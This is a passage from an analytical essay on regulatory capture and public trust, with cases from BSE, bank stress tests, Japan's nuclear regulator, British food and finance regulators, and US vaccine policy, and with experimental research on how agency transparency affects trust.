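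Beef consumption recovered faster than one might expect. Farmers Weekly's *Britons are eating healthier* gives average weekly purchases of 121 grams per person in 1995, 101 in 1996 and 114.5 in the first half of 1997. Tesco, a supermarket chain, said that its fresh beef sales had returned to their earlier level by November 1996, after falling by more than half. Bentley, in *Beefy sales let meat industry off the hook*, points out that supermarkets sold beef very cheaply after the announcement. Discounts explain less of the later recovery, since figures in Hansard (1996) imply that households paid about £4.52 a kilo in September, barely less than the £4.63 they had paid just before the announcement, while still buying 19% less.

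People could have started buying beef again without believing ministers again. By then the government had banned meat from older cattle, which were the most likely to carry the disease, and people who had eaten beef all their lives may have gone back to it out of habit.

The government set up a public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) criticises the failure to tell the public that transmission to humans now looked more likely. It does not accuse officials of hiding the growing scientific evidence that BSE behaved differently from scrapie, a sheep disease harmless to people. Some official statements called beef safe without explaining that this depended on precautions, such as keeping the riskiest parts of the animal out of food. People took these statements to mean that BSE could not infect humans, which was a significant reason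 for the "feeling of betrayal" in March 1996.

Lord Phillips and his colleagues also concluded that the ministry had not had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers, and that officials had sincerely thought the risk remote and feared an overreaction. If so, many people inferred capture from an honest mistake, as the worked example suggests they would. In the simplest version of the example, only an honest agency warns, but Dorrell's warning did not end suspicion of the government because people could see that the evidence had left him little choice. His case fits the version with a reluctant agency, which people believe when it warns but still do not trust when it reassures.

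### Stress tests for banks

Bank supervisors have an even stronger motive to reassure than food ministries, because a public warning about a weak bank can start a run on it. In 2009 American supervisors published the results of a "stress test", an estimate of how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it had enough capital to survive. Investors were sceptical beforehand. Some expected a "white-wash" that would let weak banks through, and others expected the government to nationalise the banks that failed (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010, *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*).

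The test covered the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the country's bank assets. Each bank estimated its own losses, and supervisors then challenged the estimates, using the same assumptions for every bank. More than 150 staff from three agencies took part. Peristiani and colleagues suggest that bringing in outsiders from other agencies may have reduced the risk of capture. In May the supervisors announced that ten of the banks needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital.

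Peristiani and colleagues used an event study to see whether investors learned anything from the results. They estimated how each bank's share price normally moved with the market, using data from before the crisis, and counted any further movement over three days as a reaction to the news. Shares in the banks with a shortfall rose when the results came out. Forecasters had expected a larger total shortfall, of $100 billion to $200 billion, which would explain the rise. A bank's share price fell if its own shortfall was larger than expected. Investors had already worked out which banks were weak, but they accepted the supervisors' figures for the size of each shortfall.

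The cost of insuring the weak banks' debt against default also fell, by 0.59 percentage points relative to the stronger banks. Not all analysts agree that the results moved share prices, but other evidence suggests that the tests were informative. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* found that rating agencies disagreed less about the same bank after US results came out. According to Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), in *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements*, later US tests also gave investors information about banks' resilience, and not only about the dividends they could afford.

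European supervisors published their own stress test results in July 2010 and again a year later. In 2010 only seven of 91 banks failed, and they needed a combined €3.5 billion, according to Dow Jones Newswires. Officials said the results confirmed the "overall strength" of European banks, while the cost of insuring bank debt rose slightly. Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed* lists Allied Irish among the banks that narrowly cleared the 6% capital threshold. Within months the Irish banking system had collapsed, and Ireland needed an international rescue. In March 2011, after a tougher test that used an outside firm to estimate loan losses, the Irish central bank said that four banks needed €24 billion.

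The new European Banking Authority ran the 2011 test and published about 3,200 figures for each bank, up from 142 the year before. Eight banks fell below the new 5% capital threshold, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion, according to the press release reproduced in Credit Writedowns' *2011 EU wide stress test results* (2011). FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test* reports that the capital ratio of the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia fell only from 12.1% to 10.4% in the worst case, and that just eight banks finished higher. In October, less than three months later, Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for Dexia's Belgian arm.

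Candelon and Sy (2015), in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, compared the American and European tests from 2009 to 2013. The 2009 US test had a large positive effect on bank shares, and the 2011 test was the only EU-wide one with a significant negative effect. They suggest that investors may care more about how supervisors govern a test than about the capital threshold or the amount of data.

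### Why investors believed one test and doubted the others

One difference was that American supervisors produced their own final estimates, while the European data came from the banks through their national supervisors. The European Banking Authority's *EU-wide stress testing 2011* (2011) disclaimed responsibility for errors in that data. National supervisors had reason to protect their own countries' banks, a form of capture that investors could easily imagine. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* described the test as intended "to restore confidence". Investors may expect supervisors with that aim to pass most banks whatever the facts, and so learn little from a pass.

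The American supervisors, by contrast, told more than half of their largest banks that they were short of capital. Because the supervisors had reasons to stay quiet, this warning made the nine passes more believable, which a test that fails almost no banks cannot do.

But the government also backed the American banks, which may explain much of the calm. In February 2009 the Treasury offered to buy shares in any tested bank that could not raise enough money privately, though it never had to invest through the scheme. The same week the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks over the results. Shares in the weaker banks jumped, and the cost of insuring their debt fell by 29 to 45 basis points relative to the stronger ones. This happened more than two months before the supervisors published any results. Bondholders may have relaxed because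 they expected a rescue, whether or not they trusted the supervisors.

European governments had no common fund to make a similar promise. Investors also doubted some of those governments, since Greece, Ireland and Portugal had already needed rescues by mid-2011. The negative reaction to the 2011 test could therefore reflect general alarm about government debt, or it could mean that investors believed the published figures and disliked what they showed about banks' holdings of that debt.

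Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports that the European Commission defended the test by saying that debt markets had worsened since July. FIRSTonline objected that the test had never considered a default by a euro-area country, the danger that worried investors most. The Commission's defence may be true, but as with the statements about beef, supervisors had given a reassurance that held only under certain conditions, and much of the public took it as unconditional.

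### Warnings that somebody gains from

Industry capture can make an agency warn too much as well as too little. A warning about beef hurts farmers, but a warning about a disease can help vaccine makers. People who suspect a health agency of serving vaccine makers will therefore discount its warnings, as in the third row of the table, and might find it most convincing when it calls a vaccine unnecessary.

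The World Health Organization was suspected of being captured by drug companies after it declared a swine flu pandemic in June 2009. The disease was milder than many had feared, and governments had bought large stocks of vaccines and antiviral drugs. The journalists Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (2010) that scientists who had advised the organisation on pandemic planning had also done paid work for companies that made these products. In 2011, an outside review under the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised the organisation for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. Even without the payments, a mild pandemic would have weakened belief in the next warning, because the first one looked like a false alarm.

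## Do politicians keep backing the institution?

When politicians conclude that industry has captured a regulator, they usually replace it with a more independent one. Japan did this with nuclear safety, and Britain with food and finance. In all three cases, politicians began to cut back the new regulator's powers or independence within about a decade, even where the public had come to trust it.

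### Japan's nuclear regulator

Until 2012 Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan's parliament appointed a commission to investigate. The commission spent more than 900 hours on hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

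The commission's evidence is stronger than the evidence behind most accusations of capture. The safety agency had told power companies they need not plan for a total loss of electricity, the failure that disabled the reactors' cooling, and had then asked the companies to write the justification. The commission got proof of this only by using the Diet's legal powers, after the agency failed to answer several requests. It also found that TEPCO had fought new safety rules through the industry's federation because the rules might interrupt operations or weaken its position in lawsuits. That comes close to the proof of deliberate pressure Carpenter and Moss ask for. But the commission also blamed the regulators' lack of expertise, and its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, thought that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same.

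The lower house of the Diet passed a bill to replace the agency on 15 June 2012, about three weeks before the commission reported these findings. According to *Easy Establishment of Japan's Nuclear Regulatory Agency Won't Be Permitted* (Sawada, 2012), two opposition parties, the Liberal Democrats and Komeito, had revised the government's draft to give the new body strong legal independence. The Liberal Democrats had governed for most of the decades in which the old system developed, and they returned to power six months after the vote. They may have learned from the accident, but an opposition party also has reason to want a regulator that the current government can't control.

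Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 with a chairman and four commissioners. Under its founding law, the prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and needs the same consent to dismiss one for misconduct or incapacity. Nobody who works for a nuclear operator or its trade association may serve. A "no-return rule" stops the authority's staff from moving back to the parts of government that promote nuclear power. These protections had a weak start because the first commissioners took office without the Diet's consent, which came only in early 2013.

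The authority has been tougher than its predecessor. It kept TEPCO from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant for more than two years because of security failures, and in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it. The first reactor to pass the new safety standards restarted in August 2015. By April 2026, according to the industry association JAIF, 15 reactors had restarted, compared with 54 in service before the accident. Lawsuits and reluctant local governors caused some of the delay, but a regulator that simply served the power companies would probably have moved faster.

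Public opinion on restarting Japan's nuclear plants took about ten years to turn. The blog Alphaxioms (2023) summarises polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, and *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) gives figures from the news agency Jiji Press.

| Poll | For restarts | Against restarts |
|---|---|---|
| *Asahi Shimbun*, 2013 to 2021 | Minority | 50–60% |
| *Asahi Shimbun*, 2022 | 38% | 47% |
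| *Asahi Shimbun*, February 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| Jiji Press, July 2022 | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Jiji Press, December 2025 | 44.7% | 26.1% |

None of these questions mentions the regulator, so they are poor evidence of trust in it. The timing suggests that something else changed people's minds, because opinion moved sharply in 2022 and 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices rose, while the regulator had been doing much the same job for a decade. *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy* (Nagata, 2026) also links support for nuclear power to worries about energy supply. About a third of people in that survey answered "don't know" when asked about nuclear power's future, the highest share since the series began in 2006. Many Japanese seem to have stopped opposing restarts without becoming confident that the plants are safe.

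Politicians grew impatient with the authority's independence much sooner. The founding law required a review after three years and raised the possibility of moving the authority into the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister. The Japan Times (2015) reported that the authority's foreign advisers feared it would lose its independence as a result of the review. The government's reviewers decided against the move that September, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. In 2023, though, the Diet removed the 40-year limit on a reactor's life from the law the authority enforces. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the change, which was unusual because the commissioners normally agree.

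The pressure increased in 2026. In June a committee of politicians urged the authority to become "efficient and effective" instead of concentrating on restoring public trust, JAIF reported. In July the Japan Innovation Party, an ally of the governing Liberal Democrats, proposed easing the no-return rule for younger and mid-career staff and abolishing the 60-year limit on reactors, according to JAIF. The party could cite reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who visited early in the year and praised the authority's open decision-making but also asked the government to let it recruit and move staff more flexibly. The government expects to need 11 to 14 rebuilt reactors by the 2050s, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Rebuild 2-5 Nuclear Reactors by 2040s* (2026), so it has a growing interest in quick approvals.

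Anti-nuclear groups believe that the old pattern has returned. *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence*, by the Japanese campaign group CNIC (2026), showed that employees on loan from regulated companies and their subcontractors work in the authority's licensing departments. They are a small part of a staff of more than 1,000, and the rules bar them from handling their own company's business. Kanna Mitsuta (2026), in *劣化する原子力規制* ("Deteriorating Nuclear Regulation"), complains that officials meet the industry's association repeatedly but never meet critical experts or citizens' groups, and objects to giving companies extra time to build anti-terrorism facilities. *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the authority agreed in April to start the five-year deadline when a reactor begins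 operating instead of when the authority approves the construction plan. These concessions do not show that the industry directs the authority, which was still penalising TEPCO for security lapses in March 2026.

### Britain's food and finance regulators

Tony Blair's Labour Party promised an independent food agency before it won the 1997 election, while the BSE crisis was still recent. Blair had asked the nutrition scientist Philip James to design one, and James recommended taking food safety away from the farm ministry. The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. It answers to Parliament through health ministers and may publish the advice it gives them, so a minister who overrules it can't easily hide it.

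Trust seems to have come fairly quickly. In the agency's own surveys, a little under half of the public had confidence in it around its launch, and roughly six in ten did by the middle of the decade. In the early 2020s, about three-quarters of people who knew something about the agency trusted it to make sure that food was safe and accurately described. Some of the recovery had other causes. Beef sales had largely recovered three years before the agency existed, and nothing as frightening as BSE has happened since.

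The agency kept the public's trust but still lost some of its powers. It had campaigned for "traffic light" labels that would show in red, amber or green how much fat, sugar and salt a product contained, and much of the food industry opposed them. In 2010 a new coalition government took nutrition policy in England away from the agency and gave responsibility for some food labelling to the farm ministry's successor. The government said the changes would save money, while opponents suspected that the industry had got its way. Three years later, inspectors in Ireland found horse meat in beefburgers on sale in British supermarkets, and official reviews criticised the confusion that splitting these responsibilities had created.

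The Financial Services Authority, which supervised nearly all of Britain's banks, insurers and brokers, lost its reputation in the financial crisis. In September 2007 savers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, in the first run on a British bank for more than a century. The authority's internal auditors later found serious faults in how it had supervised the bank. Its deputy chairman, James Crosby, resigned in February 2009. Crosby had run HBOS, a bank that came close to collapse in 2008, and the bank's former head of risk said Crosby had dismissed him for warning that it was growing too fast. Crosby denied this.

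The Conservatives promised in opposition to abolish the Financial Services Authority and did so in government. In April 2013 a new arm of the Bank of England took over the job of keeping banks sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over the protection of customers. Capture was only part of the case for change, because the Conservatives blamed Labour for taking bank supervision away from the Bank of England. The reform therefore also settled an old dispute between the parties.

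The new conduct regulator lost political support in about two years. Its first chief executive, Martin Wheatley, was known for being hard on banks, and in July 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, decided not to renew his contract. In 2023 Parliament gave the regulators an additional duty to help British finance grow and compete abroad. Critics thought this would encourage industry capture.

The case that trust recovered is much weaker for finance than for food. In the regulator's 2022 consumer survey, only about four in ten adults had confidence in the financial industry, although this question was not about the regulator. In 2024 a cross-party group of MPs and peers published a scathing report on the Conduct Authority after hearing from defrauded investors and former staff. British savers also kept losing money in new scandals. Trust may have been easier to rebuild in food because people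 eat every day without falling ill, and because the reform took food safety away from a ministry with an obvious conflict of interest.

### Distrust and the demand for rules

Politicians in these countries did not try to win votes by deregulating after the scandals, as they could have if perceived capture had destroyed support for regulation. Research on public opinion helps explain why.

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, found that countries where people trust each other and their institutions less tend to regulate more. They explain this with a model in which people choose whether to become "civic", meaning that they avoid harming others. Entrepreneurs who are not civic may pollute or cheat. Voters who expect many such entrepreneurs demand tight controls on business, but uncivic officials then take bribes from the businesses they control. This makes honesty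 less rewarding, so fewer people choose to be civic, and distrust and heavy regulation sustain each other. In a high-trust country, people need few rules and have good reason to stay honest.

Aghion and colleagues' model predicts that people will want more regulation even from a government they consider corrupt, because they are more afraid of dishonest businesses. International surveys fit this prediction. They also examined former socialist countries, which removed many controls while trust was low. As the model predicted, output and trust fell, while corruption and the demand for government control rose. But these were unusual upheavals, and the surveys can't show whether distrust causes regulation or regulation causes distrust.

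*Meet the Oligarchs* (Di Tella, Dubra and Lagomarsino, 2016) reports an experiment in which about 9,200 Americans took an online survey in November 2015. Most of them saw a photograph and a short text about business leaders, and another about government officials. Each text randomly portrayed its subjects as either honest and efficient or corrupt. The unfavourable text about business described leaders who used bribes to capture the government, so it is a rough test of what happens when people hear that industry has corrupted the state.

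Distrust of business increased the demand for government control. People who had read the unfavourable business text rated competition about 0.16 points more harmful on a scale of 0 to 10. They also wanted taxes on the richest 1% to be 1.2 percentage points higher, or 2.4 points higher if they had also read that officials were corrupt. Distrust of government had little effect on answers to most of the questions about regulation, but made people less willing to let officials use discretion.

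Distrust of business also reduced support for politicians who favour meetings between officials and businesspeople by 0.4 points, and distrust of government reduced it by nearly 0.6. Di Tella and colleagues worry about this because officials learn from such meetings how an industry works. A regulator that looks captured may therefore keep its mandate but lose the freedom and contacts it needs to do its job well. These effects are small, and the researchers asked about the economy in general, not about any particular regulator.

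Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies*, found a similar imbalance across many countries. Less confidence in companies went with more demand for regulation, while confidence in government made no consistent difference. Czeglédi suggests that most people judge companies by their motives. When they distrust those motives, they want the government to act, but they don't ask whether it can do so competently or compare the harm that companies do with the harm that a bad regulator would do.

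Americans also dislike regulation in general but want more of it in particular industries. In the Public Affairs Council's 2013 survey, *Lack of Trust Translates Into Perceived Need for Regulation*, 52% said government regulation of business usually does more harm than good. But the industries people trusted least, including drug companies, health insurers and banks, were also the ones that most people thought the government regulated too little.

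This helps explain why most Americans in the April 2026 KFF poll wanted more regulation of food additives while doubting the agencies in charge. The poll also suggests why politicians may not act on that demand. Asked which party they trusted more on additives and pesticides, 31% of voters chose the Democrats, 27% the Republicans and 31% neither. People may want stronger rules without defending the existing agency or rewarding a party that defends it.

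### Reputation as political protection

Daniel Carpenter, who co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, studied American government departments from the 1860s to the 1920s in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). Carpenter argues that the ones that won real freedom from politicians had earned good reputations among many groups that had little else in common. The Agriculture Department, for instance, had admirers among farmers, scientists, journalists and women's clubs, so a politician who overruled it risked angering all of them.

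*Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter's history of the FDA, separates an agency's reputation into four parts: performance, technical skill, adherence to proper procedures, and moral commitment to protecting people. The FDA gained on several of these when one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Congress gave the agency much stronger powers over new drugs in 1962. For decades afterwards, politicians who wanted to weaken the agency had to explain why they would risk another thalidomide.

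A charge of capture is mainly an attack on an agency's moral reputation, and that may be enough to remove its political protection even when people still respect its technical skill. Japan's old nuclear agency lost both its moral and its technical reputation, because the Diet's investigators judged it incompetent as well as compromised.

The theory also depends on an agency's admirers including people whose votes the government needs. An agency that only one party's voters admire has little protection when the other party governs. In the Harvard poll, most Americans still trusted the CDC three months before Kennedy dismissed its vaccine advisers, but many of those people would never have voted for Trump. In April 2026 KFF found that 67% of voters who support Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement approved of the administration's vaccine policy, compared with 17% of other voters. Even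 so, only 10% of the movement's supporters chose re-examining vaccine safety as their top health priority, while 42% chose the cost of care.

### Vaccine advice moves to states and doctors

If politicians damage an agency that people still need, others may take over its work. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had agreed its childhood vaccine schedule with the CDC for decades, issued its own advice on Covid-19 vaccines for children. In September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to make joint recommendations, and a group of north-eastern states did something similar. When the CDC shortened its childhood schedule in January 2026, the academy published a fuller one, and more than 20 states said they would not follow the federal changes.

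Many of the states had written the CDC's advisory committee into their laws, so they had to change those laws as well as their advice. In some states, pharmacists could give only the vaccines the committee recommended, and insurers were required to cover only those. Several legislatures and governors amended these rules so that pharmacists and insurers could rely on medical societies or the state health department instead. In March 2026, a federal court blocked the CDC's changes, which left doctors with competing schedules and an unresolved lawsuit.

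Doctors seem the most willing to follow the new schedules. Many paediatricians already treated the academy's advice as their standard, and parents who trust those doctors may follow it without knowing it differs from the government's. In the Annenberg survey, far more people said they would accept the academy's advice over the CDC's than the reverse. But there is little direct evidence about what parents do. Hepatitis B vaccination at birth kept falling nationally in the first half of 2026, although the academy still recommended it for every newborn. The academy's advice may have slowed the decline in some states.

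Almost all the states that broke away have Democratic governors, so the new arrangement may deepen the partisan divide over vaccines. Families living a few miles apart in Oregon and Idaho now get different official advice. A later administration could restore the old federal schedule, but Republican states might reject it using the same argument Democratic states made in 2025.

### Accusations as grounds for removal

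A charge of capture lets a government dismiss officials without showing that any of their decisions was wrong. Kennedy used it against the vaccine committee. In 2017 the head of the EPA, Scott Pruitt, used a similar argument to bar scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory panels. He said the grants compromised their independence, but he did not bar scientists funded by industry. Federal judges struck down the policy in 2020.

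A government's remedy for capture can help show whether it wants to end capture or replace one kind with another. In 2012 Japan's legislators, including the opposition, wrote rules that would bind whichever party later chose the nuclear commissioners. Kennedy and Pruitt, by contrast, changed who served but kept the power to choose the replacements.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been accused of being both too close to the nuclear industry and too hard on it. Congress created it in the 1970s by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Japan did not separate those roles until almost 40 years later. During his first presidential campaign, Barack Obama still called the commission a captive of the industries that it regulates. Supporters of nuclear power complained instead that its slow and expensive reviews were strangling the industry.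 By 2024 most of Congress agreed with them, and the Senate voted 88 to 2 for the ADVANCE Act, which directed the commission to work faster.

President Trump went much further. In Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, he accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm this caution causes. He ordered it to reorganise, to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a reason, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned the following month.

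The president complained that the commission was too strict, so he had no need to accuse it of serving industry. His critics now allege political capture. They argue that commissioners who can be fired at any time will approve whatever the White House wants, and that reactor companies would benefit. In *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*, the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, expected the order's larger effects on the commission's structure, culture and rules to come later. One appeared in April 2026, when the NRC (2026) announced plans to speed up its reviews by using data from reactors that the energy and defence departments had already authorised. The energy department also promotes nuclear power, and Congress had created the commission to make its judgements independently of the promoters.

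## Does transparency restore trust?

An agency accused of capture can publish more about its work, though it usually cannot rewrite its founding law or choose its own commissioners. A food agency that has approved a pesticide, for example, could publish the toxicology studies it relied on (evidence), explain why it judged the remaining risk acceptable (reasons), list its experts' paid work for pesticide makers (interests), and release a record of the experts' discussions (deliberation). People often call all four "transparency", but each affects trust differently and can backfire.

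### Explaining a decision

Most people know little about any particular regulator, so they tend to judge it by their opinion of government in general. Learning about one of its decisions gives them more specific evidence. The regulator's reasons should matter most to people who dislike the decision, because they examine the arguments for it more critically. But an explanation can also make people aware of a trade-off they had not noticed, or sound like an excuse.

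Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested these ideas on 1,546 Dutch adults. Each participant read about the regulator of financial markets, schools or health care. A control group read only a short description of the regulator. Everyone else read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules but had given it a year to improve, because a penalty might hurt the people who depended on it. They then read that the regulator had imposed a heavy sanction after all. Some were told nothing more, while others also read how the regulator had reached the decision, its reason (to protect vulnerable customers, patients or pupils), or both.

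People who read about the decisions trusted the regulator more than the control group did, but the text they read explained only about 2% of the variation in trust. The increase was clear for the schools and health care inspectorates but not statistically significant for the financial regulator. Announcing a decision without reasons generally raised trust as much as giving reasons, except for the schools inspectorate, where reasons raised it further. Participants found that inspectorate's decision the most difficult, probably because a large fine would take money away from pupils.

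Part of the increase may not be due to openness. Participants generally preferred the sanction to the second chance, so some may have liked a regulator that punished an offender. The control group did not read about any decision, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The three regulators also paid for the data collection, and three of the six researchers worked for them.

### Answering for a failure

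Regulators most need to explain themselves when something has gone wrong. Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, showed 1,568 Danes realistic news stories in which a regulator had failed. In one, broccoli with too much pesticide on it poisoned people. In another, hackers got personal data from an unsecured hospital server, and in a third, a bank's faulty computer system overcharged its customers. The regulator then gave one of these responses:

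- It declined to comment.
- It admitted the problem but said it had worked within acceptable standards.
- It admitted the problem but said it had lacked resources.
- It accepted responsibility and apologised.
- It accepted responsibility and said it had assigned more staff.

A control group read the story with no mention of the regulator's view.

When the story blamed the regulator for being too lax, trust was lowest if the regulator declined to comment. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the food regulator was 3.56 after silence and 4.03 after it accepted responsibility. The figures for the data protection regulator were 3.21 and 3.68. In the banking story, trust was 3.08 after silence and 3.64 after the regulator admitted the problem. These differences are between a third and two-fifths of a standard deviation.

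Aleksovska and colleagues tested each reply separately and found that only two did better than silence. Saying that the regulator had met acceptable standards helped in the food and banking stories, and promising more staff helped in the data and banking stories. Apologising or blaming a lack of resources did not reliably help. When the regulator in the banking story was accused of being too strict, no reply made a significant difference.

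These replies look less effective when compared with the control group. In the food story, people who read nothing about the regulator's view rated the regulator 3.92, almost the same as people who read that it had admitted the problem (3.93). A good reply may therefore mainly avoid the suspicion that a refusal to comment arouses, without repairing the damage from the failure itself. Even this is uncertain, because the differences between silence and the control group were not statistically significant.

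Timing may also matter. In a 2018 experiment, Grimmelikhuijsen, de Vries and Zijlstra found that a regulator lost less trust if it announced its own failure before newspapers reported it.

None of the participants could check what the regulator told them. A captured agency could also claim to have met acceptable standards, and would probably have gained as much from doing so. Explaining its decisions makes an agency more trustworthy only if someone can later check the explanation against the facts.

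### Admitting drawbacks and doubts

Publishing evidence lets others check an agency's work. Publishing inconvenient evidence should also make the agency more believable, because people are persuaded by speakers who argue against their own interest. But people may act on that evidence and ignore the agency's advice.

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read either vague descriptions of a vaccine or open descriptions of its good or bad features. Openness about the bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague descriptions did not increase acceptance, and they lowered trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

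Petersen explains the result in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. People who notice officials being vague suspect they are being misled. When people hesitate because of a known side effect, officials can respond to that concern. An open agency therefore loses some compliance now but keeps the trust it will need in the next crisis.

Openness may not always reduce acceptance. Juanchich, Oakley and colleagues (2024), in *Vaccination Invitations Sent by Warm and Competent Medical Professionals*, asked 4,038 people in Britain and the United States to rate text messages inviting them to book a Covid-19 vaccination. Half the participants belonged to ethnic minorities, who tend to trust health institutions less. Messages that described risks and benefits earned more trust than invitations without this information, particularly among ethnic minorities, and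 made people more likely to say they would book.

Wording may explain the difference from Petersen's result. Juanchich and colleagues reasoned that many people overestimate vaccine risks, so a precise statement that the risk is low, and lower than that of Covid-19, should reassure them. They also compared their messages with an invitation that contained no information, which made a positive effect easier to find. Each participant read four versions of the message, which may have made it obvious what the researchers were testing.

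In April 2021, John Kerr and colleagues ran a trial in Britain that is more relevant to people who already have doubts. They compared a message meant to persuade people to get vaccinated with a balanced account of the evidence. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people found the balanced message no less trustworthy overall, and that those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results.

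Unclear messages can also make hesitant people more doubtful. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what they heard from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of this group, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61% felt key information had been missing. These are people's own explanations, and some may have been sceptical of vaccines already.

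In March 2021, in the middle of its vaccination campaign, Denmark announced that it was suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of rare blood clots, some of them fatal. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* compares surveys of the same Danes before and after the reports. Among those who had not yet been offered a vaccine, willingness to accept one was 89% in both surveys. On a scale of 0 to 10, Danes rated the safety of AstraZeneca's vaccine at 5.35 and Pfizer's at 8.26. They lost confidence in AstraZeneca's vaccine but not in the campaign. However, Danes trust their institutions more than people in most countries do, so the same announcement might have done more harm elsewhere.

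### Real and exaggerated uncertainty

Agencies often avoid admitting uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that admitting a figure was uncertain reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Most of the reduction came when the researchers described the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

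Exaggerated uncertainty does more damage. In 2025 the CDC, at Kennedy's direction, changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The old text said there was no link, as a large body of research shows. The new text said that studies had not ruled out a link and that health authorities had ignored evidence for one. Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues tested the two texts on 2,989 American adults in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026).

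People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get recommended vaccines, trusted the CDC less and were more prone to conspiracy thinking. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the effect was similar whatever people's political affiliation, although Republicans might have been expected to welcome a revision that a Republican administration had ordered.

Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of the study's researchers, told the University of Copenhagen that officials should mention uncertainty in proportion to the evidence. The study is not an argument against admitting uncertainty, according to the university's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). But most readers cannot tell real doubt from exaggerated doubt, so a politically captured agency can present its changes as honesty.

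### Making useful data easy to find

Economists Briscese and Grignani think many people judge agencies on political grounds because looking up what an agency does takes time and seems to offer little in return. If so, making an agency's information useful and easy to find should increase trust in it.

Briscese and Grignani (2024), in *Restoring Trust in Public Institutions*, tested whether transparency restores trust. During the 2020 election campaign, they asked Americans how many people had died of Covid-19 in their state and in the country, and offered half of them a link to the CDC's online count, which they didn't have to open. Four months later, 18% of those offered the link trusted the CDC, compared with 12% of the others. Those offered the link were also more likely to have taken a Covid-19 test (36% against 28%). According to the plan for the researchers' next study, *Trust in institutions*,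 the gain in trust came from people who got mostly Republican-leaning news.

The next study, in August 2024, tested whether any contact with an agency would have the same effect. Some participants could follow a link to the EPA's local air quality figures, and others could follow a link to the location of its regional office. The air quality group was more likely to think that the agency improved their lives and was free of political influence. An agency may therefore gain more by publishing something people can use than by advertising itself.

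The six-point gain is small, but it lasted for months and occurred among people whose preferred news sources were often hostile to the agency. The gain may also depend on the subject. People have to accept a disputed judgement to trust a decision to approve a vaccine or a pesticide, but not to trust a count of deaths or an air quality reading.

### Europe's food law after glyphosate

A dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, led the EU to greatly change what its food regulator publishes. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The cancer agency used publicly available research and also considered commercial weedkillers that contain glyphosate.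 EFSA assessed the pure chemical, and its evidence included unpublished studies that manufacturers had paid for.

Outsiders could not check those studies because EFSA treated much of their content as confidential. More than a million Europeans signed a petition demanding a ban on glyphosate and approvals based on published studies commissioned by public authorities instead of industry. In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that EFSA had been wrong to withhold details of the cancer studies.

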